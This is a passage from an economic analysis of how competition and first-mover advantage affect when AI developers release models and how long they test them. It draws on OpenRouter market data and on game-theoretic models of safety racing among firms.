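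But these pioneers often had the market to themselves for years, while two AI developers may be competing over a lead of a few weeks. The marketing evidence is more relevant to a company that opens up a new market than to the question of which of two similar models should come out first.

### How quickly AI customers move

Frontier models on OpenRouter lose revenue share quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* used weekly sales of 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026 to measure how each version's share of revenue changed after its first four weeks. The typical frontier version lost half its share in 12 weeks, three-quarters in 20 weeks and about 96% in a year. Newer models from other developers took about four-fifths of what it lost.

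How quickly a frontier model loses share depends on the type of work. In programming, which accounts for about half of the usage, its share halves in about nine weeks. The same decline takes 19 weeks in finance and 29 in role-play, while translation shows no measurable decline. The study suggests that the largest coding tools process so much text that switching to a better model is soon worth the effort.

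New models gain and lose users quickly. A frontier model typically becomes one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching the marketplace, and its share there peaks after about four weeks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought in more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, then lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

Fradkin found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew users from 3.5 Sonnet, with no obvious fall in the use of rival models, so the customers who switched mostly stayed with Anthropic. A developer can therefore keep its position for much longer than any one model does, provided it keeps releasing. Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks. The lead in tokens was less stable, and Demirer and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google and xAI each held it at some point in 2025. Cheap and free models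 probably explain part of the difference, since they can generate a lot of text but little revenue.

Customers increasingly try several models, but they tend to settle on one. According to Demirer and colleagues, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still did over 90% of their work with a single model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that 36% of applications on OpenRouter used at least two models in the latest month of its data, and that the typical application used only one. A slightly better model can therefore win nearly all of a customer's business and later lose nearly all of it.

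Large companies with negotiated contracts do not appear in the OpenRouter data and probably move more slowly. According to market figures cited in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), only 11% of business teams changed supplier in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% to 27%, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. Both sets of figures can be right because spending was growing. If total spending doubles and all the new money goes elsewhere, a supplier's share halves even if it keeps every customer. Customer loyalty did not preserve OpenAI's early lead because loyal customers were a shrinking part of the market.

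The OpenRouter figures also give a rough estimate of what a week of testing costs. A model's share falls so fast that its lifetime revenue equals about 21 weeks of its early revenue if the market does not grow, or 28 to 34 weeks if the market grows about as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales have. Launching a week later therefore costs roughly 3% to 5% of the model's lifetime revenue, minus what the developer earns from its older model in that week.

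The developer bears this cost whether or not a rival is about to launch. In the study's model of demand, a product's share depends on how its ability, price and other features compare with everything else on sale, not on the order of release. A second AI model that is just as good eventually gets an equal share, with half of the shift happening in about five and a half weeks. The study did not test whether release order matters, so it can't rule out an effect. But newcomers probably couldn't take over so quickly if being first tied customers down for long.

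Being better is worth much more than being first. In the same model of demand, if one of three equal developers pulls ahead by 0.3 standard deviations, or about three and a half months of progress, its share rises from 27% to 46%.

### What losing a race costs scientists

The value of being first can be measured more cleanly in biology, because two teams sometimes finish the same work independently. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied teams that work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. Journals require these teams to upload each structure to a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it hidden for two to six months until publication. Sometimes a second team uploads the same structure during that period without having seen the first team's result. The team whose structure becomes public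 first wins the race. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, and the winners were hard to predict from the teams' experience or standing.

Scientists call losing such a race "getting scooped". The losing teams were 2.6% less likely to publish their work and nearly 20% less likely to get it into a top-ten journal. On average, their journals' impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite a journal's articles, was 0.19 standard deviations lower. Their papers received 21% fewer citations, so the winner got 56% of the two papers' total. Journal placement explained most of this gap, which shrank to 4% after adjusting for where the papers appeared. Scientists on losing teams also received 20% fewer citations to their later work.

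Reputation could matter more than being first. When a well-regarded team came first against a less well-regarded one, it got 65% of the citations, but when the less well-regarded team came first, it got only 46%. If AI customers behave similarly, an established developer has little to fear from a newcomer that launches a few days earlier.

Teams that lost before finishing could still learn from the winner. They spent 1.4 years longer on their projects than teams that lost after uploading, and they more often used an existing structure to help solve their own. They also often broadened their projects, but still received 28% fewer citations than the winners.

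It is unclear whether coming second is a bigger disadvantage in AI than in structural biology. A protein has one correct structure, so a second paper on it adds little, whereas a second AI model can be better or cheaper than the first. But a scientist can cite both papers, while most businesses give nearly all their work to one model.

### Why a believed advantage is enough

Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, asking them to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project, and then that a competitor had beaten them to publication with a paper in *Science*. Because such a project is unusually important, the table also gives the results for the most comparable real cases.

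| | Biologists' average estimate | Actual, all data | Actual, comparable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing after that | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost relative to the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Together, these errors made the biologists' fear about 14 times too large. They feared a 27% chance of losing 59% of their citations, an expected loss of about 16%, while the expected loss in the comparable cases was about 1%. Part of the gap may come from a difference in definitions, since they might have been thinking of any competing paper on their protein and not only of an identical structure. That can't explain why they also overestimated the share of citations they would lose.

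A mistaken belief like this shortens testing as much as a true one would, because a developer has to choose its release date before it knows how customers will respond. In Qi's example, if both firms correctly expect the second to earn 21% less from the same product, the first release comes at about 0.97, with a quality of 0.62. If they wrongly expect the second to earn 59% less, the first release comes at 0.36, with a quality of 0.30, and they discover their mistake only after one of them has launched.

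Both firms have to believe that the order of release hardly matters, though. A developer that knows this can take its time testing and let its rival go first. If the rival understands that the developer isn't racing, it can wait too.

Experience may not correct the belief. A developer that launches first never learns what its sales would have been if it had launched second. Among the biologists, those with stronger reputations expected to lose 57.5% of their citations and the others 61.4%, so both groups were far off. People in business may also remember the pioneers that won and forget the others, as respondents to the older marketing surveys probably did. One side's belief can also strengthen the other's. Arbel and Tokson argue that when a country treats AI as a race and speeds up, its rival sees this as a threat and speeds up too. Two companies could draw similar conclusions from each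 other's launch dates.

### Chat, business use and research

In consumer chat, people choose an app, and the developer usually changes the model behind it when a new one comes out, so the developer keeps its users even though the old model quickly loses them. Because of habit, being first with a new kind of product could be valuable for years. OpenAI's early start with ChatGPT may be an example, although OpenRouter's records do not cover consumer apps. Releasing a single model two weeks before a rival probably gives only a small advantage that is gone within weeks, because few people are likely to change apps for something their own app will soon offer.

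Among businesses that can switch easily, such as makers of coding tools, an equally good second model should get most of the way to an equal share within two or three months. As in Smirnov and Wait's rule, a lead of a few days should be worth little. Companies with long contracts and carefully tested systems may stay with a supplier for a year or more, so having a model ready when they choose one is more valuable. A developer probably gains the most when its model is the first to make some kind of work possible, but its rivals are then usually further behind than the few weeks that more testing would take.

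The advantage of being first could be greatest and last longest in AI research itself, if better models speed up work on the next ones. But a developer can get that benefit without releasing the model, so the pressure to hurry falls mainly on the checks required before its own staff can use it. Once the model has passed those checks, staff can use it for research while outside evaluators finish their tests, and rivals cannot train on its answers until it is released.

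## How the risk of harm changes the choice to launch or wait

Qi's example leaves out the harm that a faulty model does to its own developer. Including that harm can delay a launch, change nothing, or even speed the launch up, depending on who suffers when a launch goes wrong and what the firms can learn from each other.

### Launching now or testing first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, gave two firms a choice between launching a new AI technology now and testing it for one period first. A firm that tests can still launch in the second period. The outcome depends on six quantities:

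- $\lambda$ is the chance that a firm's technology is unsafe.
- $L$ is what an accident costs the firm that launched. A safe technology earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, so $L = 3$ means a loss of three periods' profit.
- $\beta$ is the chance that testing detects an unsafe technology. Tests never raise a false alarm.
- $\rho$ measures how closely the two firms' risks go together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe).
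- $k$ is the first-mover advantage: the market share that a firm keeps in the second period if it launched safely in the first and its rival joins later. It lies between 50% and 100%.
- $\delta$ is the weight of the second period relative to the first.

Once a firm launches, everyone learns whether its technology is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm withdraws it and incurs the loss $L$ only once. Two firms that launch at the same time split the market, so each gets half the profit or half the loss.

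A firm that launches untested and has the market to itself can expect to earn

$$E_s = (1-\lambda) - \lambda L$$

in the first period. If this is positive, both firms launch at once, and they would do the same if they decided together. Rivalry can therefore only do damage when $E_s$ is negative, meaning that $\lambda$ is above $1/(1+L)$. Most of the paper's results use $L = 1$, which puts that threshold at 50%. Nobody would launch a product that dangerous, but the threshold falls to 1% if an accident costs 99 periods' profit.

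A lone firm prefers launching early to testing first if

$$E_s + \delta\lambda(1-\beta)L > 0.$$

The second term is the value of learning from real use what the tests would have missed. It is zero when the tests are perfect, so a lone firm with a negative $E_s$ then always tests first.

### Why both firms may rush

Perfect tests are the simplest case for seeing what a rival changes, because nobody then has anything to learn from a launch. The only reason left to launch early is the larger market share, which is worth

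$$E_p = \delta\,\mu\,(k - \tfrac{1}{2}), \qquad \mu = (1-\lambda)^2 + \rho\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

Here $\mu$ is the chance that both technologies are safe. The head start matters only in that case, since otherwise at most one firm is left in the market. A firm launches early

- against a rival that tests, if $E_s + E_p > 0$;
- against a rival that launches early, if $\tfrac{1}{2}E_s + E_p > 0$.

Take $\lambda = 0.55$, $k = 0.8$ and $L = \delta = 1$. Then $E_s$ is −0.10, and the paper's formulas give each firm these expected profits over the two periods:

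| | Independent risks ($\rho = 0$) | Identical risks ($\rho = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 0.349 | 0.225 |
| The firm launches now, its rival tests | 0.310 | 0.260 |
| The firm tests, its rival launches now | 0.288 | 0.090 |
| Both launch now | 0.299 | 0.175 |

With identical risks, each firm does better by launching now, whether its rival tests first (a payoff of 0.260 against 0.225) or also launches now (0.175 against 0.090). Both firms therefore launch untested, and each ends up with 22% less than if both had tested. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

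With independent risks there are two equilibria, one in which both firms test and one in which both launch. Each firm does better by matching its rival, though only slightly better when the rival launches. The firms could therefore rush only because each expects the other to, even though both would prefer that both test. The paper attributes this to fear of missing out.

The difference between the two columns comes from $\mu$. If one technology is safe, a similar one probably is too, so the firms are more likely to compete for market share in the second period. Identical risks raise $\mu$ from 0.20 to 0.45 and $E_p$ from 0.061 to 0.135. In this example, the rush becomes unavoidable once $\rho$ passes about 0.53. Frontier developers build their models in similar ways, so their risks are probably far from independent.

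The fear of missing out depends on the questionable assumption that a firm with half the market bears half the loss from an accident. This is reasonable for bad medical advice, where the damage grows with the number of customers. But a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs access to only one model, even if it has few other customers. If each firm had to bear its full loss when both launch, it would earn 0.024 with independent risks and −0.100 with identical ones. Testing would then be the better response to a rival's launch in both columns. Neither firm would launch early in the first column, and only one would in the second.

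Setting $\delta = 1$ errs in the other direction. It understates the benefit of being first by treating the time after testing as no more valuable than the testing period. If a model earns the equivalent of 21 weeks of early revenue over its life, as on OpenRouter, $\delta$ would be closer to 6 for a three-week testing window. A first mover that keeps 55% of the market would then have as much reason to rush as one that keeps 80% in the example.

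### Waiting for the rival to find out

Real safety tests miss some risks, so a firm can learn from its rival's launch. If the two technologies have identical risks, the rival's launch is a perfect test of the firm's own product, and the rival bears the consequences.

Suppose that $\rho = 1$, tests catch 70% of unsafe technologies, and $\lambda = 0.65$, with the other figures as before. A firm that launches alone expects to lose 0.020, while its rival watches, launches only if nothing goes wrong, and expects to earn 0.070. If both launch early, each expects to earn 0.025. If both test, each expects to earn only 0.009, because they give up a period of sales and may still launch something unsafe afterwards. The firms would earn the most in total if at least one launched early, but each does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both test.

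Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only from the firms' point of view. They find that if an accident does enough harm to outsiders and the two periods count equally, society is best off when nobody launches early. In that case, each firm's wish to let the other go first prevents a launch that would have benefited only the firms.

A firm has less reason to wait if its rival's launch reveals little. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Such harms would also give a waiting firm little to observe. A jailbreak may spread within days, but if someone uses a model to plan an attack that happens a year later, a rival that waits three weeks learns nothing about it. The launching firm may also escape blame, which lowers $L$ and makes an early launch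 more attractive. A developer can't withdraw published model weights after an accident, so for open models the assumption of a single, limited loss also fails.

### What changes as the risk rises

The two effects dominate at different levels of risk. With $k = 0.8$ and $L = \delta = 1$, the paper's results divide up as follows:

| Chance that a technology is unsafe | What rivalry can do |
|---|---|
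| Below 50% | Nothing: both firms launch early and would agree to |
| 50% to 61.5% | Make both launch early when both would prefer to test |
| 61.5% to 73.2% | Stop early launches that would raise the firms' joint profit |
| Above 73.2% | Nothing: no firm launches early, and none would if they decided together |

When the risk is just above 50%, the expected loss from launching untested is small, and the head start can easily outweigh it. As the risk grows, the expected loss rises, the two firms are less likely to end up competing with safe products, and the rival's experience becomes more useful. When the risk is high enough, even two firms acting together would test first, though they might still launch in the second period if the tests found nothing.

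The middle rows describe outcomes that can happen only for some values of $\beta$ and $\rho$. They also assume that firms facing two equilibria settle on the one that is better for both. Without that assumption, fear of missing out can cause a rush in the third row as well.

A stronger first-mover advantage widens the range of risk in which firms rush to launch. The range ends at a 52% chance that the technology is unsafe when the first mover keeps 55% of the market, and at 61.5% when it keeps 80%. It can never extend beyond two-thirds. A larger loss from an accident lowers the whole range. If an accident costs 99 periods' profit, tests are perfect and risks are identical, a rush is possible when the chance of an unsafe technology is between 1% and 1.6%.

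One might expect better tests to make firms more patient, but the effect goes both ways. With identical risks and $\lambda = 0.58$:

- If tests catch fewer than about 85% of unsafe technologies, both firms launch early, and this is also best for them jointly. The tests are too weak to be worth a period's delay. (The paper leaves out tests so poor, below about 53% here, that firms would not rely on them.)
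- Between 85% and 94%, the tests are good enough that both firms would prefer to use them first, but each launches anyway because of the market share it would otherwise lose.
- Above 94%, testing is so valuable that a firm will do it if its rival does. Rushing remains an equilibrium too, even with perfect tests.

As testing tools improve, they therefore create a race to the bottom before they offer a way out of it. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because the firms launch just as early in the second case as in the first, and the only change is that they now have a better option than launching early.

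### When one firm's disaster harms everyone

In this model, a firm that waits doesn't suffer from its rival's accident. It may even gain, since the rival has to leave the market. This assumption fits many ordinary faults, but not a disaster that hurts every developer along with everyone else, such as losing control of a very capable AI system. Tan shows that fear of such a disaster may not restrain anyone.

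Suppose that the first firm to deploy a system wins a prize of value $V$ if the system is safe, which has probability $\pi$. The follower gets a share $S$ of the prize. Deployment costs the leader $I$, and an unsafe system costs each firm $D$. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{leader} = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I,$$

$$\text{follower} = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

The expected loss, $(1-\pi)D$, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a firm compares them. Leading is better than following whenever

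$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi},$$

and the size of the disaster has no effect on this. Waiting would normally protect a firm from an untested product, but here the firm that waits suffers just as much from its rival's product as it would have from its own.

Deployment is worthwhile in itself, with a positive expected payoff, only if

$$V > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}.$$

This second threshold does rise with $D$. Tan calls the values of $V$ between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because there a firm deploys even though it expects to lose by it. (The condition printed in the paper for such a region to exist doesn't follow from the two thresholds. The correct one is $(1-\pi)D > IS/(1-2S)$, so if the follower gets nothing, any possible disaster is enough.)

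For example, let $\pi = 0.9$, $S = 0.1$, $I = 10$ and $D = 1{,}000$. Leading is better than following once the prize is worth 14, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is worth more than 136. With a prize of 100, the leader expects to lose 29 and the follower 91, so each firm would rather lead than follow. Doubling $D$ raises the second threshold to 259 and leaves the first at 14.

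A firm that thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry. If it believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.8, going first appears to prevent an expected loss of 100. This "saviour premium" grows with $D$, so the firm that fears a disaster most may be the keenest to deploy. But going first helps only if it stops the rival from deploying its own system. If the firm just launches two weeks earlier, the rival still releases its less safe system, and the world is exposed to both risks.

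### Whether the rival would launch anyway

The follower's payoff in Tan's model is what a firm gets if its rival deploys, but it is also possible that neither firm deploys. With a prize of 100, a firm that expects its rival to wait gets 0 if it also waits and an expected loss of 29 if it deploys, so it should wait too. In that case, fear of harm deters both firms. Tan rules this out by treating the rival's advance as given, arguing that the race is already under way, and contrasts it with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that doesn't attack can expect to survive.

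In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can respond to each other. Both keep improving a technology, which raises profits but may cause a disaster that ends the profits of both. Each firm can stop for good at any time, but the danger keeps growing until both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, both stop no later than the point where the risk of one more step outweighs what a firm would gain from taking that step alone. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

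In this model, greater danger restrains the firms. With the figures from one of the paper's examples, they stop by time 3.5, or by 1.7 if the danger doubles. In the same paper, racing forever can be an equilibrium if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets firms pause and resume. Racing is the only equilibrium of the kind it studies when shared risk is low, and is ruled out when that risk is high.

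Tan's result is therefore better read as describing what happens when firms have given up on cooperating. Some developers say they haven't. According to *Racing to Ruin*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better. Such statements are easy to make, but they express the preferences one would expect if the obstacle to a pause were mistrust rather than indifference to the danger.

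### Who bears the loss and who gets the prize

Even if the rival is certain to launch, the risk of harm fully cancels out of the choice to launch or wait only when the follower suffers the whole loss, as it would in human extinction. In most lesser disasters, the firm responsible would lose more than its competitors, and some of its customers might switch to the follower.

Part of the damage from an accident would still fall on other developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 American nuclear accident, which would make the public lose trust in all developers and could cause a slump in the industry. Every developer gains if nobody causes such an accident, so each is tempted to leave the expensive precautions to others.

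If the follower suffers only a fraction $f$ of the leader's loss, leading beats following when

$$V > \frac{I + (1-f)(1-\pi)D}{(1-2S)\pi}.$$

The disaster is back in the firm's calculation. The table keeps the earlier figures and shows how valuable the prize has to be before a firm would rather lead:

| Follower's share of the prize | Follower suffers the whole loss | 90% of it | Half of it | None of it | Deployment worthwhile in itself |
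|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 28 | 83 | 153 | 136 |
| 30% | 28 | 56 | 167 | 306 | 175 |
| 45% | 111 | 222 | 667 | 1,222 | 222 |

A firm deploys at an expected loss only when the prize is worth more than the figure in one of the middle columns but less than the figure in the last column. In the top row, this can happen unless the follower avoids nearly all of the loss, but in the bottom row it can't happen if the follower avoids a tenth or more of it.

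Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, because the first truly general AI would give its owner lasting dominance. Ordinary releases look more like the bottom row, since an equally good follower tends to catch up. But a large share for the follower protects less against an early launch than the table suggests, because $I$ covers only what a firm has yet to spend when it decides to deploy, and a finished model's training is already paid for. If $I$ is 1 instead of 10, a follower that gets 45% of the prize and suffers the whole loss would rather lead once the prize is worth 11. Yet even if deployment cost nothing, a follower that escaped a tenth of the loss would not want to lead for a prize worth less than 111. Whether the firm responsible for the harm suffers more than its rivals may therefore matter more than how unequally they share the prize.

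The prize still matters a great deal in other models of shared disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calibrates a model of three labs that choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. When the labs compete, they get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, that stage would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

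Removing the contest for commercial leadership closes more than 90% of that gap, even though each lab still ignores the danger it creates for the others. If the risk at full speed is 25%, it closes 69%. Both figures come from removing the contest first, and averaging over both possible orders lowers them to 65% and 44%. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at an assumed speed, and nothing else in the model could explain a race that fast. The percentages therefore reflect how strong the contest would have to be to produce that speed, not how strong it has been measured to be.

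In two models of competition between states, the stakes of losing affect how dangerous the competition is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that when a disaster would affect everyone, races are usually more dangerous if a small lead is more likely to decide them. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind and only moderately hostile to its rival doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Such a state can accept losing, as can a developer that expects to win its customers back with its next model.

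## How the number and closeness of rivals matter

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all compete at the frontier, but most theoretical models of this competition so far include only two firms. Adding a rival can increase the pressure to release early, but it also changes the market in other ways, and in some models it delays the first release or makes every firm more careful. The effect also depends on how far behind a rival is and whether the other developers know this.

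### A third firm in the release example

Qi adds firms to the two-firm release example by leaving the leader with 70% of the market and dividing the other 30% equally among the followers. With $N$ firms, the first release comes at the date $t^*$ that solves

$$0.7\,V(t^*) = \frac{0.3}{N-1}\,V(2.40).$$

A third firm halves what a follower can expect, so the firms keep undercutting each other for longer. The first release moves from 0.38 to about 0.17, and its quality falls from 0.32 to 0.16. A fourth firm moves the first release to 0.11. Qi calls this a "concentration paradox" because a market with fewer developers would be safer, but competition authorities usually want more of them.

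This result rests on an odd assumption about where the third firm gets its customers. If the leader always keeps 70%, the newcomer takes customers only from the other follower. The leader then sells 4.7 times as much as each follower, up from 2.3 times with two firms, so the first-mover advantage has doubled along with the number of followers. Suppose instead that the newcomer draws customers from both firms in proportion, so that the leader still sells 7 units for every 3 that a follower sells:

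| | Two firms | Three firms, leader keeps 70% | Three firms, leader keeps its 7:3 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's share | 70% | 70% | 54% |
| Each follower's share | 30% | 15% | 23% |
| Date of the first release | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Each firm's profit | 0.215 | 0.107 | 0.165 |

In the last column, the third firm makes everyone poorer but does not change the date at all, and neither would a tenth.

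The fixed share looks even stranger when the advantage is small. With two firms and a 51% share for the leader, the first release comes at 1.67. If a third firm enters and the leader's share stays at 51%, the first release comes at 0.44, even though customers are no more loyal to whichever firm releases first. The last column of the table is probably closer to how AI customers behave. On the OpenRouter marketplace, newer models took most of what an older model lost, and there is no obvious reason why a new model wouldn't also take customers from the market leader.

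### Why launches can come together

The corrected two-firm example, in which one firm leads and the other waits for a long time, cannot explain why four developers released frontier models within six days in November 2025. In *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) studied firms that choose when to make an investment whose cost falls over time, where each further investor lowers the others' profits. They proved that two firms never invest at the same moment but that three or more sometimes do.

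An example with made-up profit figures shows how this happens. It keeps the discount rate and the falling cost of adoption from Steg's example, and assumes that a firm earns 0.018 a year while it is the only adopter, 0.012 once two firms have adopted and 0.006 once three have.

| | First adoption | Second adoption | Third adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | Year 17.2 | Year 26.5 | |
| Three firms | Year 20.1 | Year 20.1 | Year 35.2 |

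The last of the three firms has no one left to race, so it waits until year 35.2 to adopt. The second adopter therefore shares the market with only one other firm for a long time. This makes firms compete for second place, which brings the second adoption forward to year 20.1, when coming second is no more profitable than coming third. A firm would have to adopt even earlier to have the market to itself. But a firm that could earn 0.018 a year forever would not want to adopt before year 21.4, because the technology is too expensive until then. No firm wants to go first alone, so two adopt together.

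In this example, adding a third firm delays the first adoption by almost three years and brings the second forward by more than six. The result depends on how much a firm gains by coming second rather than third. If two adopters earned only 0.008 each, that gain would be smaller, and the three firms would adopt in years 16.0, 28.4 and 35.2.

If AI launches cluster for this reason, being alone at the front can't be worth much more than sharing it with one rival. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler point out that one can use clustered dates this way to put an upper limit on how much profit a firm loses when a rival joins it. But one can't tell from the dates alone why the launches clustered. Other economists found that banks adopted cash machines sooner once their rivals had done so, and that grocery stores did the same with optical scanners. They explained this by what firms or their customers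 learn from earlier adopters. AI developers can also launch together because they had finished models waiting, or because they all got the same new chips at about the same time.

### Dividing resources among more firms

A new rival could also make a developer less careful without changing any launch date. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

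If the industry has a fixed amount of money, staff and computing power, then in the model, each firm spends a larger fraction of its share on speed when there are more firms. The industry as a whole moves faster, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. The model has no launch dates, so its results don't directly apply to the length of the testing window. The closest parallel in testing is a developer that keeps its release date but moves engineers from red-teaming one AI system to building the next.

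Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. Below it, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, the danger is so great that even the winner's expected payoff is negative, but the firms race anyway, for much the same reason as Tan's firms. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race.

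More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on danger depends on the number of competitors. When that number is below the critical size, a richer firm can fund more safety work as well as more speed, and the danger falls. Above the critical size, more resources increase the danger, so a developer's wealth doesn't guarantee careful testing.

A year earlier, one of the three economists had reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that two rivals are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone more careful. In that model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and more likely to win, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everybody. The chance of catastrophe depends only on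 the developer with the loosest restrictions, so any stricter developer could loosen its restrictions to the same level without adding to the danger. All developers therefore end up with the same restrictions, and the one most eager to win determines how loose they are.

What holds the developers back is the fear that loosening a little more will set off the catastrophe. They stop only where loosening by 1% would lower the chance of survival by at least

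$$\frac{(N-1)\,m\,v}{N\,(N+v)}$$

percent. In this formula, $v$ is the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe, and $m$ measures how decisive a technical advantage is. When $m$ is near zero, everyone has about the same chance of winning, and when it is very large, the strongest technology almost always wins. A higher figure means that the developers accept more danger. With $m = 1$, it comes to:

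| Value of winning, compared with the loss | 2 rivals | 3 rivals | 5 rivals | 10 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Equal | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.133 | 0.082 |
| Ten times | 0.417 | 0.513 | 0.533 | 0.450 |

Two rivals are the worst case only if winning is worth less than avoiding the catastrophe. More rivals can reduce the pressure to take risks because a small technical gain is less likely to decide the winner when there are many contestants. But if winning is worth ten times as much as avoiding the catastrophe, the pressure keeps growing until there are four or five rivals. Polborn's result therefore applies better to human extinction, which most people would not risk for a market lead, than to a faulty release that costs every developer a few months of sales.

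Changing the number of rivals may not help much if a small advantage is decisive. However low the value of winning, all developers drop their restrictions entirely if $m$ is high enough. Dropping them is always one possible equilibrium, because a developer that tightens its own restrictions while the others have none falls behind and makes nobody safer.

The two models give different results mainly because they hold different things fixed. In the 2025 model, restrictions use up no money or staff, and each new rival has technology as strong as everyone else's. In the 2026 model, safety and speed draw on the same budget, and budgets shrink as the number of firms grows. Neither model clearly matches frontier AI, where a new company usually brings new money but also has to bid for the same chips and researchers.

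### A rival that is further behind

Counting firms treats them all as equal threats, but a leader can wait longer when its rival is slower. In the release example, a firm that develops faster than its rival only needs to release just before the rival would be willing to release first. That date is 0.38 if the rival works at the same speed, 0.62 at half the speed, and 1.30 at a tenth of the speed. The leader's quality at release rises accordingly, from 0.32 to 0.46 to 0.73.

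Qi concludes instead that a slower rival makes the leader release earlier. With a rival at half speed, the paper's formula puts the release at about 0.30. But the formula compares the faster firm's profit from leading with the slower firm's profit from following, and neither firm chooses between those two. Comparing each firm's profit from leading with its own profit from following gives the later dates.

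Even these dates probably overstate the threat from a distant rival. In the example, a rival making almost no progress would bring the release forward from 2.40 to about 1.91, because whoever releases first gets 70% of the market even with a nearly worthless product. Real customers would ignore such a product, so the leader would not need to hurry. One rival with a finished model is likely to affect testing more than five rivals that are six months behind.

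### Knowing how close a rival is

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argued in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) that races become more dangerous when teams know about each other's progress. In their model, each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals the safety level it chose. If the winner chose 0.3, there is a 70% chance of disaster.

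Suppose two teams have abilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each considers a win by the other as bad as a disaster. If both abilities are public, the stronger team chooses a safety level equal to the gap between them, because with any more safety, the weaker team could win without giving up safety entirely. A gap of 0.1 leads to a 90% chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.8 to a 20% chance. The average gap is one-third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%. If neither team knows even its own ability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

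The uninformed teams are safer because each thinks the race may already be won or lost, in which case a slight cut in safety would change nothing. Teams that know they are close to each other know that a slight cut could decide the race.

Hostility also matters. Armstrong and his co-authors call it enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing to another compared with suffering a disaster. If a rival's safe victory is half as good as a team's own, the uninformed teams take no risk, while the informed ones still cause a disaster 42% of the time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, suggests that companies may have less enmity than hostile states, either because the first-mover advantage is weak or because a disaster could threaten an economy that all the firms depend on.

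In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early version of their work on technology races between states, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) traced the case against openness to two extreme assumptions. One is that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. When they instead let the chance of winning rise more gradually with a team's performance, they found that public knowledge of every team's ability is often safer than each team knowing only its own.

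Public knowledge has two opposing effects in the model. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, because the weaker team is unlikely to catch up. Teams that discover they are close cut corners on safety to get ahead. In the example above, public knowledge makes the race safer whenever the gap is larger than 0.5, but it makes the race more dangerous overall, because three-quarters of all pairs are closer than that and close teams race very hard when any lead is decisive. When luck plays a larger part, only teams that are very close still race hard.

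The other extreme assumption is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the risk too, and the more it matters, the greater the danger. This is because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and because each team is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. Their assumption fits AI releases better, since criminals can also misuse the second-best model.

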